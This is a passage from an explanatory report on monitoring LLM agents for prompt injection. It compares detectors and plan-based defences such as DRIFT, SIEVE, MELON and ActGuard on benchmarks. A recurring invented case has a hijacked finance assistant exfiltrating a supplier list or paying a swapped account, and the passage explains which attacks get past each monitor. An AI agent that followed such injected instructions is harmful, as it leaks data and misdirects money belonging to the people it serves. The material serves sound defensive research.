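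Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on simulated agents for hospital triage and company procurement. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had a new sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong details. The table compares two language models with and without TraceAegis.

| Method | Triage precision | Triage recall | Procurement precision | Procurement recall |
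| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 97.5% | 77.7% | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 92.7% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 59.2% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B with TraceAegis | 72.2% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 71.3% |

TraceAegis improves detection most for runs that follow a familiar sequence of tool calls but have the wrong details. On the procurement agent, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 such runs alone and 130 with TraceAegis. Gemma missed 86 of them even with TraceAegis, so detection depends heavily on which model checks the rules. With every model tested, TraceAegis caught all 150 procurement runs that had a new sequence.

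*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* calculates that about half of the runs in the test set were abnormal. At that ratio, GPT-OSS-120B's triage results imply a false positive rate of about 8%. The model's precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer.

To see which parts of TraceAegis mattered, Liu and colleagues removed each in turn and measured the change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when both are perfect. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.948 to 0.499 without the levels, but only to 0.892 without the rules. Removing the levels did more damage because the rules depend on them. Without them, the language model had to summarise whole runs, and it mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single confused rule.

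Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's system for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In one attack, the agent wrote its final report before checking the program's behaviour. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, or 94.3%. The company really used this system, but its own staff staged the attacks in a sandbox, and the agent followed a fairly fixed workflow. Liu and colleagues describe the 94.3% as accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no false positive rate for this test.

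### Which features carry the signal?

TraceAegis learns from normal runs. A supervised detector also learns from runs that somebody has labelled as attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, used such detectors to find out which information helps most. He compared two kinds of features:

- Metadata features consist of the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the response.
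- Content features represent the meaning of the arguments and responses as lists of numbers, which a small language model produces from the text.

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching the web. The attacks alter the arguments of tool calls, the responses or both. Each detector scores sessions by how likely they are to be attacks. Zavrak measured the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

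The results depended heavily on how the sessions were split between training and testing. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both sets. Splitting by task keeps all of a task's sessions in one set, so the detector is tested only on tasks that were not in its training data.

| Features | AUROC with a random split | AUROC with a split by task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
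| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata, splitting by task lowered the score by 0.258. Zavrak concludes that the detector had memorised which tools belong to which tasks. For example, if most training sessions that used a calendar tool were attacks, the detector could score well by flagging every session that used the tool. Such a detector would be useless to a company whose staff use the calendar every day. With content features, the score fell by only 0.101, which suggests that they capture something more general about the attacks.

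The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of features. Zavrak represented each session as a graph whose links show the order of the calls and where data from one call appeared in another. Three graph neural networks scored between 0.891 and 0.917 on content features, and a plain neural network without the links scored 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored highest at 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions.

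Tool names can still help to reveal an attack, despite these results. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly leave the choice of tools unchanged, so the metadata contained little evidence of them. In the finance assistant's compromised run, the names alone show two extra calls. The swapped bank account is closer to the attacks that Zavrak studied and resembles the kind that was hardest for his detector to catch. In a breakdown of one test with a graph network, the detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 36.8% of those that changed arguments alone. A single new file path or identifier barely changes the numbers that represent a call's meaning.

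Zavrak's high scores on content may also come partly from the detector recognising one model's writing style. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but every attack targeted the same one, glm-4-flash. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model, but the content still might. A test using only glm-4-flash sessions would show whether the detector relies on style, but the dataset has too few harmless sessions from that model.

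Zavrak's detectors did worse on ATBench, a second dataset with about 500 harmless and 500 attacked runs and more than 2,000 tools. The XGBoost detector caught 64.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 27.4% of the harmless runs. He attributes the difference to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, which typically had two or three calls.

Supervised detectors also need examples of attacks, which a company may not have. On RAS-Eval, a graph network trained with all the training labels scored 0.944, but with 1% of them it scored 0.584, little better than guessing. Training with 10% of the labels raised the score to 0.800 but still required a few hundred labelled sessions, most of them attacks. Zavrak tried to reduce this need by first training the network on unlabelled harmless sessions, but this gave no reliable advantage.

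His detectors classify a session only after it ends. They also require the opt-in arguments and results, so a company that omits this content from its records for privacy could use only the metadata version, which scored 0.640.

### TrajAD: finding the faulty step

An alarm about a whole run does not show an investigator where the run went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to build a detector that also identifies the first faulty step. The detector needs the user's instruction and the full transcript of the agent's stated reasoning, actions and results, whereas TraceAegis can work from a gateway's records.

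To train it, Liu and colleagues started from successful runs in an existing collection that covers mathematics, general reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They inserted an error at a chosen step, then had a language model continue the run as if the error had really happened. Because they chose the step, they knew the right answer without having to label each run by hand. The errors fall into three groups:

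- The agent fails the task because of faulty reasoning or a wrong action.
- The agent completes the task but wastes steps, for example by going round in a loop.
- The agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

The result was 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

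On test runs from the same tasks, TrajAD had an F1 score of 81.8%, averaged over normal and faulty runs, compared with 70.4% for the same language model without the training. Training helped much more with finding the faulty step, raising the score from 5.5% to 53.8%. An answer counted only if it named the right step and described the error in roughly the right words. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing.

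They then trained a version without any of the simulated physical tasks and tested it on those tasks. It judged whether a run was faulty almost as well as a version trained on them (83.1% against 83.8%), but it was worse at finding the faulty step (38.3% against 52.5%). In an unfamiliar setting, TrajAD may therefore be fairly good at raising an alarm but often point an investigator to the wrong step.

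Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD to check an agent every few steps, stop it when something goes wrong and return it to the point before the error. This would work for an ordinary mistake by the finance assistant, such as relying on an outdated purchase order, if TrajAD detected it before the payment. Returning the agent to an earlier point couldn't recall an email already sent outside the company. TrajAD was tested on complete runs, so its scores don't show how well it detects errors in a run still in progress.

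The errors in TrajAD's training data were ordinary failures, with no injected instructions, so there is little reason to assume it would recognise an attack. It might flag calls 6 and 7 as wasted steps, but it might also flag call 5, which departs from the obvious course too.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Companies can already get monitoring that combines cheap checks with a closer reading of suspicious runs. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces separately from the running agent. It works in three layers:

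1. Simple statistical and machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions.
2. A further analysis decides whether each of those sessions is a threat and explains its verdict in plain language.
3. A detailed check examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

The service looks for misuse of tools, including through indirect prompt injection, and for abuse of identities and privileges. It also looks for agents that abandon their assigned role, failures that spread from one agent to another, and runaway use of computing resources. Its findings appear in Security Command Center, Google's product for managing security problems.

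The analysis happens outside the agent's own loop, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also doesn't hold back a call until the check is finished. Google Cloud describes the assessments as "near real-time", but the finance assistant could have emailed the supplier list before any finding appeared. The finding could still help the company warn its suppliers and stop the assistant from reading the same email again. Microsoft Defender can check some agents' calls before they run, but the agent has to wait.

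The layered design saves money because the more expensive analysis covers only a fraction of the sessions, but the first layer limits what the others can find. Exporting and emailing a supplier list might well stand out as unusual, whereas a payment to the wrong account might never reach the second layer if the amount and the tools used are normal. Google Cloud's overview gives no recall or false positive rate for any of the layers.

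The service also requires the agent to run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. The agent's logs must be in the United States and include the text of prompts and responses. The company has to request access through a form, then turn the analysis on for each agent. Until it does, the service lists the agent as monitored but doesn't analyse its logs.

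## How can a monitor detect that a plan changed after a tool result?

A monitor with no history of earlier runs can still compare an agent's calls with the request that started the run and look for calls the request doesn't explain. An injected instruction does harm by changing what the agent does or tells its user, so it makes sense to look for a change of plan after a tool result.

A plan mutation is a change in the actions an agent intends or takes, made after it reads a tool result. Filling in a missing detail doesn't count. If the finance assistant planned to pay the amount on invoice 1042, learning that the amount is €4,650 completes the plan without changing it. A mutation can be harmless, such as looking up purchase order 311, or harmful, such as emailing the supplier list to a stranger.

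*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) defines a successful injection in similar terms. The agent's next action is *a*ₜ = π(*q*, *C*ₜ), where *q* is the user's request and *C*ₜ is what the agent has read while working. An attacker changes *C*ₜ to *C*′ₜ, and the attack succeeds if the resulting action differs, in a way that matters to the task, from the action the clean text would have produced. A monitor of a live run has only *C*′ₜ, so it needs another way to determine what the agent should have done.

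### Four visible forms

A change of plan can show up in the tool calls in four ways. Each can be harmless or harmful, and the examples below are invented variations on the finance assistant's run.

| Form | Harmless version | Harmful version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added call | The assistant looks up a purchase order that the invoice mentions | The assistant exports the supplier list and emails it out |
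| Dropped call | The invoice turns out to be paid already, so the assistant skips the payment | The first email tells the assistant to ignore the second, so it never opens it |
| Changed order | The first email concerns invoice 1042, so the assistant opens the invoice before the second email | An "urgent" email gets the assistant to pay before it has read the invoice |
| Same tool, changed arguments | A supplier has moved banks, and the payment goes to the new account | An email supplies a thief's account number for the payment |

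A monitor that checks calls as they arrive cannot immediately detect that the agent has dropped a planned call, because there is no call to check. The omission becomes visible only when a later call depends on the missing step, or when the run ends.

Some injections leave every tool call unchanged. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hidden text that tells an agent to recommend the hotel "Riverside View" in its final answer. The agent makes the same searches it would have made without the hidden text, so comparing calls would not detect the injection.

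### Finding a plan to compare with

Agents such as Codex don't have to write a plan down. The harness could ask the agent for a plan at the start, but the agent may later revise it for good reasons or because of a prompt injection. A monitor could instead infer the plan from the first few calls or from past runs. But by the time the monitor has seen enough calls, the agent may already have read the attacker's text.

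Several recent defences therefore have a language model write the plan before any outside text comes in. They differ in the details, but the method is roughly this:

1. A planner receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It sees no tool results.
2. The planner lists the calls it expects. It fills in the arguments that the request settles and, in some systems, records where the rest should come from.
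3. The monitor intercepts each call the agent proposes, before the call runs.
4. The monitor compares the tool and its arguments with the list. Some systems also compare the order.
5. A matching call runs. Depending on the system, a mismatch leads to a block, a closer check or a question to the user.
6. Some systems add an approved deviation to the plan, so that later steps can build on it.

The email in call 3 can't influence this plan, because the planner finishes before the assistant opens the email. But this protection depends on trustworthy tool descriptions, since the planner reads those. Weng and colleagues hide some of their test attacks in tool documentation, and an attack placed there could reach the planner.

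For the finance assistant, the planner has only the user's request to summarize the week's supplier emails and pay invoice 1042. It might predict that the assistant will list the emails, read them, read the invoice and hand over the payment. The comparison would then be as follows.

| Call | Result of the comparison |
| --- | --- |
| 1. List this week's supplier emails | Expected |
| 2 and 3. Read the two emails | Expected tool, but the planner couldn't know which emails would be there |
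| 4. Read invoice 1042 | Expected |
| 5. Look up purchase order 311 | Not expected |
| 6. Export the supplier list | Not expected |
| 7. Email the file to the outside address | Not expected |
| 8. Hand over payment of invoice 1042 | Expected tool, but the planner couldn't know the amount |

Call 9 belongs to the payments agent, which would need a plan of its own.

The comparison flags both the purchase-order lookup and the outside email because the request mentions neither. A deviation is therefore a reason to investigate but is not yet evidence of an attack. The systems below differ mainly in how they investigate deviations.

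### AgentDojo, the usual test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that much of this work uses. It gives an agent simulated email, Slack, banking and travel services, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill stored in a file. The attacker's goals include sending as much money as possible to their own account. Pairing these goals with user tasks in the same setting produced 629 attack cases in the first version, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900.

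AgentDojo hides injected instructions where an agent would come across them, such as in an email or a file. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent moved money as instructed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A second is the share of user tasks the agent completes, since a defence could stop every attack by blocking everything. All the figures below come from simulations of this kind, not from agents in real use.

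Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple plan comparison called a tool filter. The model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and it can't use any others. With the filter, only 7.5% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, partly because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send something. The filter fails when the result of one call determines which tool comes next, or when the tools for the task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases.

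### PlanGuard: a planner that never sees outside content

In PlanGuard, Gong and Deng have an isolated planner write a set of permitted calls, which they call the reference set. PlanGuard then sorts each proposed call into one of three groups:

- If the tool and arguments both match an entry in the set, the call runs.
- If the tool isn't in the set at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

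The third group exists because models phrase the same thing differently. The planner might write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek", and an exact comparison would block a valid call. The model that judges these cases also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which could contain some of the attacker's argument if an injection has already influenced the agent.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, an older benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and the defence. They told the agent that it must execute any command found in a tool's return, so that the model's own resistance to injected commands wouldn't hide the effect of PlanGuard. With PlanGuard, the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to 0%.

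Exact matching alone also reached 0%, but it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. With the language model's check, the overall false alarm rate was 1.49%.

InjecAgent's design makes the perfect score less surprising. The benchmark has separate lists of 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so most attacks presumably needed a tool that the plan didn't contain. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentDyn* that InjecAgent's tasks are also a single step long, which gives an agent little reason to depart from a plan. Gong and Deng report no task completion rate. They say their method adds two model calls, one for the planner and one for the check, but give no token count.

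PlanGuard would block calls 5, 6 and 7 of the finance assistant's run. The purchase-order lookup would stay blocked because the language model reviews only arguments. Since the reference set is unordered, PlanGuard also wouldn't detect a payment made too early, a skipped step or a duplicate payment.

### DRIFT: checking deviations against the user's intent

DRIFT's planner writes an ordered sequence of calls, with a checklist of the arguments each call needs and where their values should come from. When the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT sorts the unexpected call by what it could do:

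- "Read" calls only fetch information, and DRIFT lets them through.
- "Write" calls create, change or delete data.
- "Execute" calls affect third parties, for example by sending an email.

For the last two kinds, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's intent. If it does, DRIFT runs the call and adds it to the plan. Otherwise DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests. A separate component, the isolator, reads each tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request before they enter the agent's memory.

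DRIFT would allow the purchase-order lookup in call 5 as a read. It might also allow the export in call 6, depending on how the model classifies it. Call 7 sends something to an outsider, so DRIFT would compare it with the request and probably refuse it. The supplier list could then remain in the assistant's memory, but it wouldn't leave the company.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested DRIFT on AgentDojo with four models. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 51.7% to 1.7%. With GPT-4o-mini, they added DRIFT's components one at a time.

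| Setup | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with deviations checked | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Full DRIFT, with the isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it used to complete. Checking deviations instead of refusing them recovered most of those tasks and let in a few more attacks. With the fixed plan, completion dropped sharply once a task needed three or more calls, whereas it held steady when deviations were checked.

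The full system used 2.37 million tokens on the benchmark, compared with 0.82 million for the undefended agent, or nearly three times as many.

DRIFT did less well on AgentLure, a benchmark that Weng and colleagues built because AgentDojo's requests usually specify what to do. AgentLure's 40 tasks leave details open, as in a request to pay the latest electricity bill, and its injections are written to fit the documents around them. Each task is paired with eight kinds of attack, for 320 cases. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 8.1%, but the task completion rate when there were no attacks fell from 92.5% to 80%.

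### SIEVE: a costlier check only for doubtful calls

DRIFT needs many model calls, many of them for steps that ordinary code could have checked. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to use the language model only for cases that code can't settle.

SIEVE's planner draws an intent graph. Each node is an expected tool call, and the links show which calls must come first. For each argument, the graph records one of three sources:

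- a fixed value from the request, such as invoice number 1042
- a named field in an earlier result, such as the amount due on the invoice
- an earlier result as a whole, if the planner can't tell in advance which part will matter

Code then compares each proposed call with the graph. The call gets "Pass" if it fits exactly one node that is due and every argument has the expected value. It gets "Deviation" if no node fits or a known value is wrong. The remaining cases are "Unresolved", for example when an argument comes from free text. A call that passes runs immediately, and the rest go to the second layer.

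The second layer computes a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

*S* = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated justification is to the user's request. A language model judges necessity, which is whether the task requires the call given what has happened so far. The tests use preset values for the reliability of the source and the risk of the tool. SIEVE approves a call that scores 0.8 or above, blocks one that scores 0.5 or below, and asks the user about any in between.

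As an invented example, suppose the purchase-order lookup scores 0.8 for relevance, 0.9 for necessity, 0.5 for its source and 0.1 for risk. Its weighted total is 0.08 + 0.63 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.85, so it runs. If the outside email scores 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, its total is 0.23, so SIEVE blocks it.

The necessity score is weighted so heavily that a call scoring below about 0.71 on it can't be approved automatically, whatever its other three scores, and a call scoring below about 0.28 is always blocked. In an AgentDojo test with the model Kimi K2, removing the necessity score raised the attack success rate from 0.53% to 4.95% and lowered task completion under attack from 82.5% to 66.5%.

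On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, SIEVE reduced the success rate of the strongest type of attack from 41.3% to 0.8%. On AgentLure with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reduced the rate from 33.1% to 5.9%. It also completed 39 of the 40 attack-free tasks, compared with 33 for DRIFT using the same model.

The table lists the main results for the three systems. Models and attacks differ between benchmarks, so only the last two rows can be compared directly.

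| System and model | Benchmark | Attack success rate, without and with the defence | Tasks completed without attacks, before and after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanGuard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | InjecAgent | 72.8% → 0% | Not reported | Two extra model calls |
| DRIFT, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% | 2.9 times the tokens |
| SIEVE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AgentDojo, strongest attack | 41.3% → 0.8% | 89.7% → 87.6% | Not reported |
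| DRIFT, DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentLure | 33.1% → 6.6% | 100% → 82.5% | 29,945 tokens and 32.5 model calls per task |
| SIEVE, DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentLure | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% | 17,837 tokens and 7.1 model calls per task |

SIEVE's results on AgentLure also show how common harmless deviations are. With no attack present, SIEVE sent an average of 2.05 calls per task to the second layer, compared with 3.60 for a version that sent every monitored call there. More than half of the monitored calls in these runs were therefore ones that code couldn't match to the plan.

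### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

AgentDojo is an easy test for defences that rely on a plan. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. For example, an agent asked to pay a named bill can predict both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it starts.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps. Every task requires replanning. Each also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all such instructions can't finish any of the tasks.

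With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks. DRIFT lowered this to 30% and the tool filter to 8.3%. With CaMeL, a defence that turns the request into a fixed program at the start, the agent completed none. But only 0.8% of attacks succeeded against the agent with DRIFT, compared with 37.8% against the undefended agent.

Li, Wen and colleagues attribute DRIFT's losses to its dependence on the initial plan. Their results have some credibility because Hao Li, the lead author of AgentDyn, also led the work on DRIFT. But agents in the tests were told to finish without asking for confirmation. DRIFT might have completed more tasks if a user had been available to approve unexpected steps, though this would have meant interrupting people.

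### The expected tool with the wrong payee

If an injected email swaps the supplier's bank account, the agent still calls the expected tools, and only the account number in the hand-over changes.

The comparison can catch this if the user's request specifies the argument's value. In an example from Li, Liu and colleagues, a user asks for a flight from Paris to London and an injection asks for one from London to New York. Both flights use the same booking tool, but DRIFT's checklist already contains Paris and London as the user's cities, so the injected flight doesn't match it.

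But users often leave such details to the agent. Weng and colleagues describe a bill that contains the real account number and a note requesting a second payment of the same amount to another account as a "service charge". The tool filter allows the second payment because the task requires the payment tool. Gong and Deng acknowledge a similar gap in PlanGuard. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can infer that a payment is due but not who should receive it.

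SIEVE can do better if the tool returns structured data. The graph can require the account number to come from the invoice's payee field, so a number from an email would be a deviation. A second payment would also be a deviation, because the graph includes only one. If the invoice is free text, the account number is unresolved and the language model has to decide. SIEVE stopped all 40 of AgentLure's attacks that put the attacker's values into a valid tool call.

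None of these checks helps if the attacker controls the source that the plan tells the agent to trust. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in all 19 AgentLure attacks that got past SIEVE. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. Following that instruction matched the user's request, and nothing in the run showed the original description.

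A doctored invoice would produce no deviation either, because the plan is to pay the account the invoice names. The company would have to compare the account number on the invoice with the one it has on file.

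## How can a monitor show that a tool result caused the change?

Comparing an agent's calls with a plan can show that the agent did something unexpected, but not why. To attribute the change to a tool result, a monitor has to determine whether the agent would have made the same call without the text in that result. The finance assistant would not have made call 7 if the second email had contained only the delivery notice, because it would have had no reason to write to the outside address.

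The most direct test would be to delete the planted text, run the step again and see whether the call disappears. But the monitor doesn't know which text to delete, and by call 6 the assistant has read two emails, an invoice and a purchase order. The second run might also differ by chance, because a language model can make different choices given the same input. Asking the agent for its reasons is no more reliable because, as *AttriGuard* points out, a compromised model can make up a justification for what it did.

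### MELON: hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request instead of the suspicious text. In an ordinary run, the agent's next call depends on both the request and what the agent has read. After a successful injection, it depends mostly on the injected text:

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

So if the model makes the same call without seeing the request, the call probably came from something in the tool results. MELON checks for this each time the agent proposes a call:

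1. It joins everything the tools have returned into one text, leaving out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
2. It gives this text to the model with a neutral prompt, which asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds.
3. It stores any tool calls the model makes in this masked run, along with those from earlier masked runs.
4. It compares the agent's proposed call with the stored calls, using lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the similarity to any of them is above 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

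MELON stores the masked run's calls because the two runs can reach the attacker's task at different times. The finance assistant reads an invoice and a purchase order before it exports the supplier list. The masked run has no invoice to pay, so it might try to export the list as soon as it sees the planted email. MELON could still match that stored call to call 6. If the assistant ignored the email, the masked run might still make the call, but MELON would find no match and let the assistant continue.

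Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models and four styles of attack. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. Repeating the user's request in the agent's prompt raised that share to 76.3%, with an attack success rate of 0.32%.

MELON compares only the tool calls, because two runs can make the same harmful call but describe it differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared the whole response instead, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.3%.

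Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models, 48 succeeded through the agent's answer, for example by having it recommend an expensive purchase, so there was no harmful call to compare. In another 10, the tool results already contained some of the information the attacker wanted. The agent used that information, but the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent made up information or called tools that didn't exist.

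The paper's title describes MELON as a "provable" defence, but that label applies to an extended version that averages the results of many masked runs with different neutral prompts. With 100 prompts and a clear enough gap between harmless and hijacked calls, the formula puts each error rate below 0.04%. The formula assumes that errors in different runs are independent, which is doubtful because the same model reads the same text each time.

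AttriGuard keeps the user's request and changes the tool results instead. It reruns the step with versions of the results that keep the facts but remove, as far as possible, anything the agent could take as an instruction. The rerun starts from the agent's actual earlier actions, so that small differences don't build up. If the agent still makes roughly the same call, the user's request probably supports it. If the agent no longer makes the call, AttriGuard blocks it. On fixed attacks from two benchmarks, *AttriGuard* reports an attack success rate of 0% with four models and a loss of about 3% in task completion.

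The two tests can disagree when the user and the attacker want the same action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the supplier list to an auditor, and an email contains the same instruction. MELON could raise an alarm because the email alone is enough to produce the call, while AttriGuard could allow the call because the user's request alone is also enough.

### ActGuard: finding the passage behind a call

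MELON can show that something in the tool results prompted a call, but it doesn't identify the passage. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) try to find the passage and remove it so that the agent can finish the user's task.

Each time the agent proposes a call, it also names one to three tools it might need next. This forecast determines how ActGuard examines the next call, but doesn't restrict the agent. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, the forecasts matched the agent's behaviour in 65.9% of cases, compared with 10.2% for plans of the whole task.

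ActGuard divides the earlier tool results into passages of 80 to 180 characters and merges near-duplicates. Without merging, an attacker could repeat an instruction, and hiding one copy would have little effect because the others would remain. If the agent proposes a tool that wasn't in the forecast, ActGuard does the following:

1. It finds the five passages closest in meaning to the proposed call and its arguments.
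2. It picks the most likely tool from the forecast as a reference.
3. It hides each passage in turn and measures how this changes the probability of the proposed tool and of the reference tool.
4. If a passage favours the proposed tool over the reference tool, ActGuard sends it to a verifier, which is another language model.

Even if the tool was in the forecast, its arguments, such as an account number or an email address, could still come from an attacker. ActGuard therefore searches for the five passages closest to the arguments and sends them directly to the verifier.

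In both cases, the verifier reads the user's request, the proposed call, the earlier tool results and the selected passages with their surrounding text. If it finds no injection, the call runs. Otherwise, ActGuard replaces the injected passages with a placeholder, has the agent choose again and checks the new call. It allows up to two such repairs per action.

The score for an unexpected tool uses the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the tool's name, divided by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the name. If ℓ is this value with all the text present and ℓ₋ₛ is the value with passage *s* hidden, the score is:

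Δ(*s*) = [ℓ(proposed) − ℓ₋ₛ(proposed)] − [ℓ(reference) − ℓ₋ₛ(reference)]

In an invented example, the finance assistant proposes to export the supplier list when the forecast was that it would hand over the payment. Each tool's name is one token. With the planted text present, the export has a probability of 0.60 and the payment 0.20. With the text hidden, they are 0.05 and 0.70. The score is ln(0.60/0.05) − ln(0.20/0.70), or about 3.74. This is above the threshold of 0, so the passage goes to the verifier.

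These probabilities come from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when the agent runs on another model. This lets ActGuard work with closed commercial models, but the score only measures what would have changed Llama's choice. The score is good evidence about the agent if the two models respond to the passage in similar ways.

The table gives the results on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which every task requires the agent to change its plan.

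| Agent's model | Attack success rate, without and with ActGuard | Tasks completed without attacks, before and after | Tasks completed under attack, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 26.7% | 7.7% → 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0% | 70.0% → 60.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% |

Gemini's improvement when there were no attacks can't come from stopping injections. Some of it may come from the new prompt ActGuard gives the agent, which tells it to keep using tools until the task is done. DeepSeek resisted most attacks without help, so ActGuard stopped few additional ones, and the agent completed a seventh fewer tasks with ActGuard than without it. The defence may therefore be less worthwhile for a model that is already capable and hard to attack.

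Checking the arguments was the most important part of the method. On AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, removing this check raised the attack success rate from 3% to 24.5%, while removing the comparison with the reference tool raised it only to 6.5%. The method also depends on its verifier. In that role, GPT-5-mini caught 97.4% of the injected passages, and 87.5% of the passages it marked were injected. The other 12.5% were harmless text that the agent might have needed.

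*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also looks for influential passages before asking a language model to judge them. It measures influence by attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it processes a later one. A separate open model finds three stretches of text that receive the most attention from the agent's action. A second model then judges these against written rules, such as a rule that instructions necessary for the user's task are not injections.

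The rules make decisions easier to inspect, and a company can change the rules. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 31% to 1%, and task completion fell from 73% to 70%. On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of its tasks. However, high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused an action. ActGuard tests this more directly by removing the passage and measuring what changes.

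### DriftNet: labelling every step of a log

An investigator may have only the log of a finished run and no way to query the agent's model. A small model can learn to recognise hijacked runs from such logs if it has enough labelled examples. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, provide 12,536 synthetic runs for this purpose, with a label on each of their 71,024 steps:

- "Benign" means that the step serves the user's task.
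- "Injection point" means that the tool result contains an instruction the agent later follows.
- "Hijacked" means that the agent's action serves the attacker.
- "Failed injection" means that the tool result contains an instruction the agent refuses.

The labels appear in a fixed order for each kind of run. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of run | Order of labels | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
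| Full hijack | Benign steps, injection point, hijacked steps to the end | The assistant reads the planted email, sends out the supplier list and never pays the invoice |
| Partial hijack | Benign steps, injection point, one or two hijacked steps, benign steps | It exports and sends the list immediately, then pays the invoice |
| Delayed execution | Benign steps, injection point, benign steps, one hijacked step, benign steps | It reads the invoice, emails the supplier's details to the attacker, then pays |
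| Failed attack | Benign steps, failed injection, benign steps | It ignores the planted text and pays the invoice |

A single "point of compromise" can't describe all of these. In a partial hijack, it could mark where the attack began, but it wouldn't show that the agent recovered. An investigator who distrusted everything after that point might cancel a legitimate payment. If the point marked only the first harmful action instead, the investigator wouldn't know which email to quarantine, and the assistant might read it again.

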